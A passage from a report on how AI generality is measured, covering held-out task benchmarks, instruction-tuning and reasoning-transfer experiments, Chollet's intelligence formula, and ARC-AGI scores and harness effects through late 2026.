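The tasks in XLand were new to the agent, but the people who built the agent also built the tasks. Chollet's stricter condition is that the developers shouldn't know the test either. The General Video Game AI competition, which supplied the results of 23 programs discussed earlier, has met this condition since 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition's games, which are short text files that define how objects behave and what happens when they collide. New games are therefore easy to write, and *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) counts more than 180.

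Programs in the competition's original track have 40 milliseconds to choose each move, according to *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (2019). They can use a simulator of the new game, so they need no training and have no training score to compare with their score on new games. Success shows that a search method works on many games, but not that a skill has transferred between them. The competition later added a track without a simulator, in which agents have to learn by playing.

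Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo cite an earlier finding that different programs did best on different games. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) used the same framework to study how to find the best program for each game without running every program on every game dozens of times, a goal that makes sense only if the best program varies.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition created four extra, hidden games for evaluating the entries. This made it harder for entrants to tune their algorithms to the 16 public games.

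### Weak on everything, or narrow?

An agent that succeeds on 20 per cent of held-out tasks may have learned skills that don't transfer, or it may be weak at everything. Its training score helps to show which. The obvious statistic is the ratio of the held-out score to the training score, which stays the same if both scores double. The table gives this ratio, calculated for this report from the published results.

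| Test | Agent | Training score | Held-out score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 100 levels | Small network | 99.5% | 66.8% | 0.67 |
| CoinRun, 16,000 levels | Small network | 89.2% | 87.6% | 0.98 |
| ML10 | MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 0.71 |
| ML10 | RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 0.41 |
| ML45 | MAML | 40.7% | 39.9% | 0.98 |
| ML45 | RL² | 70% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| ML45 | PEARL | 14.5% | 22% | 1.52 |

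The ratio solves only part of the problem. On ML45, PEARL has the highest ratio but the lowest scores on both training and held-out tasks. On ML10, RL² beats MAML on both kinds of task, yet its ratio is much lower. The size of the gap can also mislead. Cobbe and colleagues warn that in some Procgen games the gap is small only because the agents do badly on both training and test levels.

PEARL's ratio also suggests that the training and test tasks differ in difficulty. In CoinRun, the training and test levels come from the same generator, so they should be about equally hard, but in ML45 the five held-out tasks may be easier than the average training task. Each held-out task also counts for 20 percentage points, so one easy task could account for most of PEARL's 22 per cent.

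Holding out different tasks in turn would reduce this problem, but covering all 50 Meta-World tasks would take ten rounds of training instead of one. The Adaptive Agents Team instead divided the agent's reward by the reward it earned after further training on the test tasks. Both rewards come from the same tasks, so an easy test set can't inflate the ratio. But an agent that still performs poorly after this training can get a high ratio, so the raw scores are needed as well.

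Evaluators should subtract the chance success rate from each score before dividing the held-out score by the training score. If an agent scores 60 per cent in training and 40 per cent on held-out tasks, the uncorrected ratio is 0.67. If random play scores 20 per cent on both sets, the corrected ratio is 0.5, so the agent has kept only half of its advantage over chance.

### How far a skill has travelled

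A held-out score is evidence of transfer over the distance between the training and test tasks, but few benchmarks measure that distance. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal earns reward and the other doesn't. Suppose the only relevant facts are whether the agent is near a purple sphere and whether it is near a yellow one, which gives four possible situations. If the goals are "be near the purple sphere" and "be near the yellow sphere", only one of them earns reward in two of the four situations, so their distance is 0.5.

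They used such distances to keep the tasks that guided training away from the test set. This is stricter than excluding only exact copies, which could leave near-duplicates in the training set. But the measure compares the tasks' rules rather than the skills they require. The two sphere goals need almost the same skill, despite their distance of 0.5. "Be near the purple sphere" and "be near the purple sphere while seeing the opponent" are only 0.25 apart, yet the second may require chasing the opponent across the map.

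A practical alternative would be to measure distance by the extra training an agent needs to reach a fixed score on a new task. Stooke and colleagues found that about 30 minutes of extra training on a new task could greatly improve their agent's score, while training from scratch often failed completely. But this measure would depend on the agent as well as the tasks. In CoinRun, the larger network needed far fewer levels than the small one to close the same gap.

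The number of held-out tasks also limits the conclusion. An agent that can do only 55 per cent of the tasks of a given kind would still pass five randomly chosen ones about one time in 20, so an agent that passes all five might still fail almost half of the others. The Adaptive Agent's 1,000 test tasks remove most of this uncertainty, but only for tasks from the same generator. Its network takes goals only in XLand's own format, so it couldn't attempt an Atari game without changes.

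## Language models tested on unseen kinds of task

Unlike the Adaptive Agent, a language model can attempt any task that someone can describe in words, so it is much easier to test on unseen task families, the third sense of generality. But developers train these models on a large part of the public web, which makes it much harder to be sure that a family is unseen.

### Keeping whole types of task out of fine-tuning

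In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. Three experiments in 2021 and 2022 left whole types of task out of fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Material | Types of task | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 62 datasets | 12 | One type at a time |
| T0 | 62 datasets | 12 | Four types |
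| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 tasks | 76 | 12 types, with 154 tasks |

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN by fine-tuning a model with 137 billion parameters on tasks phrased as instructions, as described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. To test translation, they fine-tuned a copy on every type of task except translation, and they did the same for the other types. They also excluded closely related tasks. For example, they left out paraphrasing when they tested natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The averages below are new calculations from their published scores for prompts without examples.

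| Held-out type | Before fine-tuning | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (5 datasets) | 47.0 | 56.2 |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 60.9 | 77.4 |
| Answering questions from memory (4) | 35.9 | 56.6 |
| Translation (6, on a scale of overlap with human translations) | 10.0 | 31.0 |

FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues point out that the model has to finish a text in these tests, which it had already learned to do in pretraining.

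In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, while holding out four types of task at once: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and choosing between senses of a word. T0 beat its untuned counterpart on all 11 datasets of these types, and it matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on nine of them. The researchers grouped datasets by format and not by the skill required, so the training tasks and the held-out tasks could both require a skill such as common sense.

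*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) had the largest collection of tasks. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference answer. On the held-out English tasks, fine-tuning raised an 11-billion-parameter model's score from 30.2 to 62. Copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5, and a model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, so the fine-tuned model covered about 73 per cent of the distance between copying and direct training. A related model scored higher on tasks in other languages, at 66.1, but covered only 36 per cent of the corresponding distance, because copying scored 50.3 there and direct training scored 94.

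More varied training helped in all three experiments. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, the average score on three held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. When Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, the median score rose on all five datasets they checked. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training tasks added roughly the same number of points, while using more than 64 examples per task made little difference. This suggests that variety mattered more than the amount of practice on each task.

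The effect of model size is less clear. Fine-tuning made FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, but it improved a T0 model with 3 billion parameters. Webson and colleagues suggest that T0's different pretraining or more varied prompts could explain the difference.

### What pretraining may already have taught

These experiments controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, so a held-out type of task is new only relative to fine-tuning. Webson and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are ready-made training examples for answering questions from memory. They suspect that such material explains much of language models' ability to do apparently new tasks.

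Developers also have a good reason to train on held-out tasks, because doing so makes a better product. T0++, the largest version of T0, added so many datasets that inference was the only one of the four original types still held out. With commercial models, outsiders may not know what was in the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether InstructGPT, one of the models they compared, had trained on their test tasks.

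Evaluators can check for contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched that data for sequences of about 13 words that matched the test questions. In one inference dataset, only 14 of 1,000 questions had no match. Most of the matches were in Wikipedia passages that the questions quoted, not in the sentences to be judged, so they probably gave away few answers. Across all datasets, removing the matching questions didn't consistently lower FLAN's scores. This is mildly reassuring, but a score on 14 questions is very weak evidence, and the search would miss reworded or translated questions. It also checks only for copies of individual questions, so it wouldn't detect whether a model had seen thousands of other inference problems in pretraining.

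### Substitutes for a held-out family

Evaluators can write new tasks instead. Webson and colleagues used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks by many contributors. On 13 of them, at least one version of T0 beat all the ordinary language models that Google had trained for comparison. But new tasks lose their value once they are on the web, and a new question may still be of a familiar kind. This year's mathematics contest has new problems, for example, but a model may have trained on decades of earlier contests.

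Programs can generate new questions indefinitely. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators of problems in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with adjustable difficulty and automatic marking. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 such environments. In one, the model sorts a list by reasoning through the steps. A sorting program would be faster, but the aim is to teach the reasoning. A model can't memorise the answers to an unlimited supply of questions, but a new question from a familiar generator has only the lowest level of novelty. To test breadth, an evaluator has to hold out whole generators, and must then decide whether, for example, sorting numbers and sorting words are different families of task.

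Ying and colleagues use a private test set to keep the questions off the web, and the ARC-AGI puzzles also have private sets. The type of question may still be familiar, since a developer can prepare a system with public examples or write similar ones.

Altering a known task gives more direct evidence of memorisation. For example, an evaluator might ask for sums in base nine instead of base ten. The method of carrying digits is the same, but remembered sums no longer help. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the model had relied on recall, although the altered task may simply be harder, as base nine is for most people. Testing people on both versions would help to separate these explanations.

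### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Many newer experiments study reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and code are popular training domains because their answers are easy to check. If the improvement carried over to other domains, developers could build a broadly capable model by training it in only a few domains.

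In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared over 20 models and found that most models that had become good at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. They then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate solutions written by a larger model.

| Average score | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
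|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. They divide the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiply by 100. The index is a poor measure because a small gain in mathematics inflates it. A third copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, barely improved at mathematics but had the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5. The index also depends heavily on one planning test, ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7 and all three trained copies scored between 65 and 69. Recalculating the index from the published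 scores gives 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation. Without ACPBench, these fall to 15 and about zero.

The individual scores are stronger evidence for reinforcement learning. On a coding test, it raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each kind of training moves a model from its original behaviour. When the models wrote a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply. Imitation had changed the ranking of 158, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematical argument. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the source of the training text as well as the training method. The imitating copy learned from another model's text, while the reinforcement learning copy learned from its own.

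Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer in more directions. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained a separate model on 3,000 examples from each domain and tested each model on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suspect that mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, so training of almost any kind can bring out what the model already knows about them.

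Transfer was also weaker on harder tests within the same domain, and training on harder problems could make it worse. Training a model on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture raised its score on a contest test from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered its score on simple programming from 82.3 to 73.1.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Outside mathematics, Huan and colleagues found the clearest gains in science and code, two of the domains that improved easily in the Guru experiment. Cheng and colleagues, however, gave transfer a small advantage by choosing the version of each model with the best average across all the test tasks, including those from other domains. Webson and colleagues had avoided this by using only the training tasks to choose a version of T0.

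Training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on each separately, or better. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Guru model averaged 43.3 over 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4 for the best rival. But on both of the benchmarks outside its six domains, it did slightly worse than a rival trained mainly on science and mathematics. Its lead at that size therefore came from covering more domains, not from transfer to new ones. A larger version led on both benchmarks, narrowly on one and clearly on the other.

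Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four domains and tested each in the other three. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped in other domains much more than training in those domains helped in mathematics, which appears to be the reverse of the Guru result. The paper's explanation is that mathematics needs a symbolic precision that other domains don't teach. Test difficulty might also contribute, since scores on hard mathematics also improved little after training in other domains in the Guru experiment. The paper reports statistical bounds on accuracy rather than measured scores, so its figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

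*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the questions a model trains on from the way its answers earn rewards. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Chat seems unlikely to teach much mathematics, so this supports the idea that training brings out existing ability. Improvement on open-ended requests, however, required a judging model. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a growing range of methods for handling conflicts between domains during joint training, which suggests that the minimal interference Cheng and colleagues found among six domains may not be typical.

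### Skill, format or recall

A model's score on a held-out family of tasks may rise because the model acquired a skill that transfers, learned how to present its answers, or started to use something it learned in pretraining. Some of the experiments above included controls that help distinguish these explanations.

One control is to give the original model a few worked examples, which show it the task and the answer format without changing its weights. On a set of trivia questions, FLAN's original model scored 18.4 without examples and 55.1 with ten, while FLAN scored 55.0 without any. Fine-tuning could hardly have taught FLAN the answers to unrelated trivia, so nearly all of its gain must have come from learning how to respond. On one inference dataset, however, fine-tuning added something that examples alone did not, since the original model stayed at about 39 with examples while FLAN reached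 47.7.

Changing the prompt is another way to detect dependence on format. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from one sentence-completion test, T0's score rose from 33.7 to 57.9. T0 scored only 32.3 on Wang and colleagues' tasks, which have instructions in a different style, about the same as the untuned model. In either case, testing with a single prompt would have misrepresented T0's breadth.

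Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of their model on the same tasks with the instructions removed. It averaged 37.3 on four held-out types of task, compared with 55.2 for FLAN and, by a new calculation, about 38 for the original model. This copy did no better than the original model, but the test required it to follow instructions, which it had never practised. Another copy, which was given the name of the task in both training and testing, averaged 47, so about half of FLAN's gain over the original model remained without any instructions.

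A useful control for reinforcement learning is to reward answers at random. If the score still rises, the model can't have learned the improvement from the rewards. Cheng and colleagues cite studies that found large gains from random or wrong rewards, and from training on a single example. These effects were strongest in Qwen models. Cheng's and Huan's teams both used Qwen models, so their results may overstate how much transfer to expect in other models.

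To test for recall, evaluators can let the original model try each question many times. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 5 per cent of the time would have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raised its single-attempt score to 60 per cent would have made it more reliable at something it could already do.

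In the Guru experiment, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version on contest mathematics at 64 attempts, which suggests that it already had the ability before training. The larger original model never caught up. Cheng and colleagues warn that the result depends on how much randomness the evaluator allows in the answers. The control also fails on multiple-choice tests, because someone guessing among four options has a 94 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

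The best candidate for a newly learned skill is the zebra puzzle, a logic problem about who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues generated a new test set of these puzzles, and both Guru models solved some that their original models missed even after many attempts. But the Guru models had trained on zebra puzzles, so this is evidence of learning rather than transfer. They scored 39 and 45 per cent, while models trained mainly on mathematics scored between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. Answer format may explain part of that gap. The test gives partial credit, so a readable grid filled in at random should earn some points, and scores so close to zero suggest that the marking program could not read many of the answers.

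## ARC-AGI and tests made of new puzzles

The models that improved at zebra puzzles had practised them. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that each follow a different rule, so practising some should help little with the others. Later editions are called ARC-AGI, and they are the best-known attempt to measure generality in the third sense, on unseen task families.

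### Three levels and a human scope

Chollet distinguishes three levels of generalisation, according to how far a task may depart from anything the system has met before:

- Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, after many examples. An image classifier has it, and in his view CoinRun's new levels test nothing more.
- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. One of his examples is a robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
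- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no examples except humans and possibly some other animals.

Chollet could have added a fourth level for every task in the universe, but he rejects it as a goal. He argues that the mind has limits, as the body does. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, even though humans did not evolve to climb Everest, but would die almost anywhere else in the universe. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. So Chollet considers only tasks within human experience, and he opposes Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale.

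This makes the choice of tasks explicit, which is better than leaving it implicit in a reference machine. It also means that a system can't get credit on the test for abilities that people lack.

A fair comparison between AI systems and people has to allow for what people know at birth. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people have innate assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. ARC puzzles are meant to require these assumptions but nothing that people have to learn, such as language or the meaning of an arrow.

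### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In symbols, it is the average over all tasks in the scope of

ω · θ · Σ Pr(*C*) · GD / (P + E)

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there half the time loses credit.

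The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and *H*(*S* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that solves it when given *x*.

- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is *H*(*S* | training solution, initial system) / *H*(*S*). The training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
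- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system contained before training: (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | initial system)) / *H*(*S*).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that training supplied, added up step by step and divided by *H*(*S*).

Chollet describes generalization difficulty (GD) as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but his equation gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is clearly what he means.

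He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, but is longer. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest rule that fits past data needs a lot of rewriting to work on future data.

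Suppose a solution is 100 bits long. Two systems each start with 20 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. Adding the training solution still leaves 40 bits missing, so GD is 0.4. The training data contain 40 relevant bits. The first system learns them the first time it sees the data, so E is 0.4 and the fraction GD / (P + E) is 0.67. The second learns nothing until it sees the data again, so the same bits count twice, E is 0.8, and the fraction falls to 0.4.

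### Generality or learning speed?

The formula measures how efficiently a system learns. A system that starts with a solution to every task in the scope would be extremely general in the ordinary sense, but it gets zero because nothing is left to generalise and GD is 0.

The formula also doesn't measure how evenly a system learns across tasks, because it averages over them. It accounts for breadth only through the scope, which the evaluator must set beforehand. If the average covered only the tasks each system can learn, a narrow but quick learner would score higher than a broad but slower one.

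The formula counts information, not time, so "speed" isn't quite the right word for what it measures. A system that needs a year to learn from ten examples does as well as one that needs a second. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Similarly, efficient learning over a wide scope is good evidence of generality, but a system can also be broad because it already knows a great deal.

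Nobody can calculate the formula, since Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. ARC is a practical substitute. It limits priors by requiring only core knowledge, and limits experience by giving only a few examples.

### From grids to games

An ARC puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30, in up to ten colours. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair might have green lines on a black background, and the second might be the same except that some black cells have turned yellow. After two or three pairs, most people notice that the yellow cells are the ones the green lines enclose. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

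*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest edition, recounts the history of the first two. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by continuing to train on each puzzle during the test. Language models that answered without first reasoning did badly, whatever their size. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first commercial models to make clear progress.

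ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, or several rules applied in sequence. Over 400 people tried the puzzles, taking about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first edition.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best AI systems | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the year's competition | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
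| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with repeated refinement by the company Poetiq | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |

The figures for late 2025 come from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and they are hard to interpret without each system's cost or size. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle and Poetiq's system cost $30, while NVARC's model had only 4 billion parameters.

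ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win a series of increasingly difficult levels. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

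The designers used a rough version of Kolmogorov complexity to test whether each game was new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Of the 135 environments, 25 are public; these are easier and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the public puzzles outnumbered the private ones by about ten to one. The private environments are designed to use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones.

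### Counting actions

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a human's:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game of five levels, and the total score is the average over all games. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would score only 4 per cent.

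*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. Efficiency in actions is a reasonable proxy for the experience term in Chollet's formula, but it leaves out priors. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions because it would already have learned what to try. Chollet's original paper advised against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and today's language models plainly have such priors.

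The total also mixes breadth with performance. Three very different agents would all score about 40 per cent:

- one that plays the first three of five levels in every game as efficiently as the human and then gets stuck
- one that finishes every level with 58 per cent more actions than the human
- one that plays 40 per cent of the games perfectly and fails completely at the rest.

As with the capped mean in Atari, only a score near 100 per cent guarantees breadth across the test.

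The human reference is also easy to misread. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The reference for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the reference was stricter and used the second-best of the ten players. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the launch table with 0.37 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised table in April with 0.50 per cent.

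### Six months of scores

These are results on the semi-private games without special settings for any provider, an arrangement that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

| Model | When in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch, as revised in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Between launch and July | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

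ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize attributes the higher score to a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built.

An overall score of 62.7 per cent doesn't establish breadth, because a system could get it while failing completely on 20 of the 55 games. To score 99.9 per cent, Astra must have scored about 92 per cent or more on every game, so it was competent at all of them.

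With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human reference on 96 per cent of levels. The models either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. But the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

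EconoTimes was still reporting those two scores on 28 October, in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). By December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. No newer model can improve much on 99.9 per cent, so any further progress would have to appear under the Standard harness.

### What the harness adds

OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material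 instead of deleting it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2. The comparison is unsound because Sol's figure comes from the easier public games. The complaint was still justified, and Chollet largely accepted it. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but allows general settings available to all customers if the settings and cost are reported.

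An earlier experiment supports his distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but it scored zero on another game with or without the harness. The skill came from the researchers, and it didn't transfer to the other game. The Provider Adapter worked on 55 games that OpenAI had not seen, so it can't have contained solutions to them.

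Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory was the main obstacle.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning affected the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the Standard harness, turning reasoning off gave a better score than setting it to low, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons more in its visible reply, which that harness keeps.

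TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the harsher conclusion that the scaffolding contributed more than the reasoning did. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from a different harness. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline overstates this. An adapter that only preserves and condenses a model's own thoughts has no skill at games. The generality belongs to the model and its memory together, as it does in a person, and the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. The adapter therefore seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, and it also tests whether a model can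 decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do this too, and now publishes both scores.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better or whether systems are still improving. With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated in about six months. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark".

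ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have a narrow format, fixed rules in which the same action always has the same effect, and a definite way to win. ARC Prize is considering how a future test might cover open-ended innovation, which has no definite way to win.

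### Does each edition become familiar?

All 135 games use the same grid and controls, so *The Relativity of AGI* would probably count them as one task family. That family has not been new since ARC Prize published the format, even though each private game is.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models' familiarity with similar puzzles undermined the first two editions of ARC-AGI. Developers can have a model invent and solve millions of grid puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. A private puzzle then resembles one the model has practised, even though nobody has leaked it. The foundation also reports that OpenAI said it trained an early version of o3 on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. When Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as numbers, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those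 numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the games became public. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's record to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

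Witness is one researcher's benchmark, and Astra's jump may have a different cause from Opus 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also succeeded outside ARC's format, beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended.

So a high score on a new edition becomes weaker evidence of generality as the edition ages, even if the private games stay secret. The scores least affected by practice should be those of models built before the format was public, and in March these were all below 1 per cent. But those models played without their private reasoning, and Sol's results show how much that can lower a score. Running the March models again with the Provider Adapter would help show how much of the rise since then came from better memory and how much from newer models that could have practised.

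## Two-axis scales of performance and generality

ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI, although the model had nearly mastered ARC Prize's games. Whether a system is AGI depends on both how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can handle, and some schemes grade the two on separate axes. These schemes treat generality as breadth across domains and mostly place systems by judgement instead of calculating a score.

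### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known scheme is Levels of AGI, from Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) arranged AI systems in a grid whose rows grade performance and whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

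| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Services that pass tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
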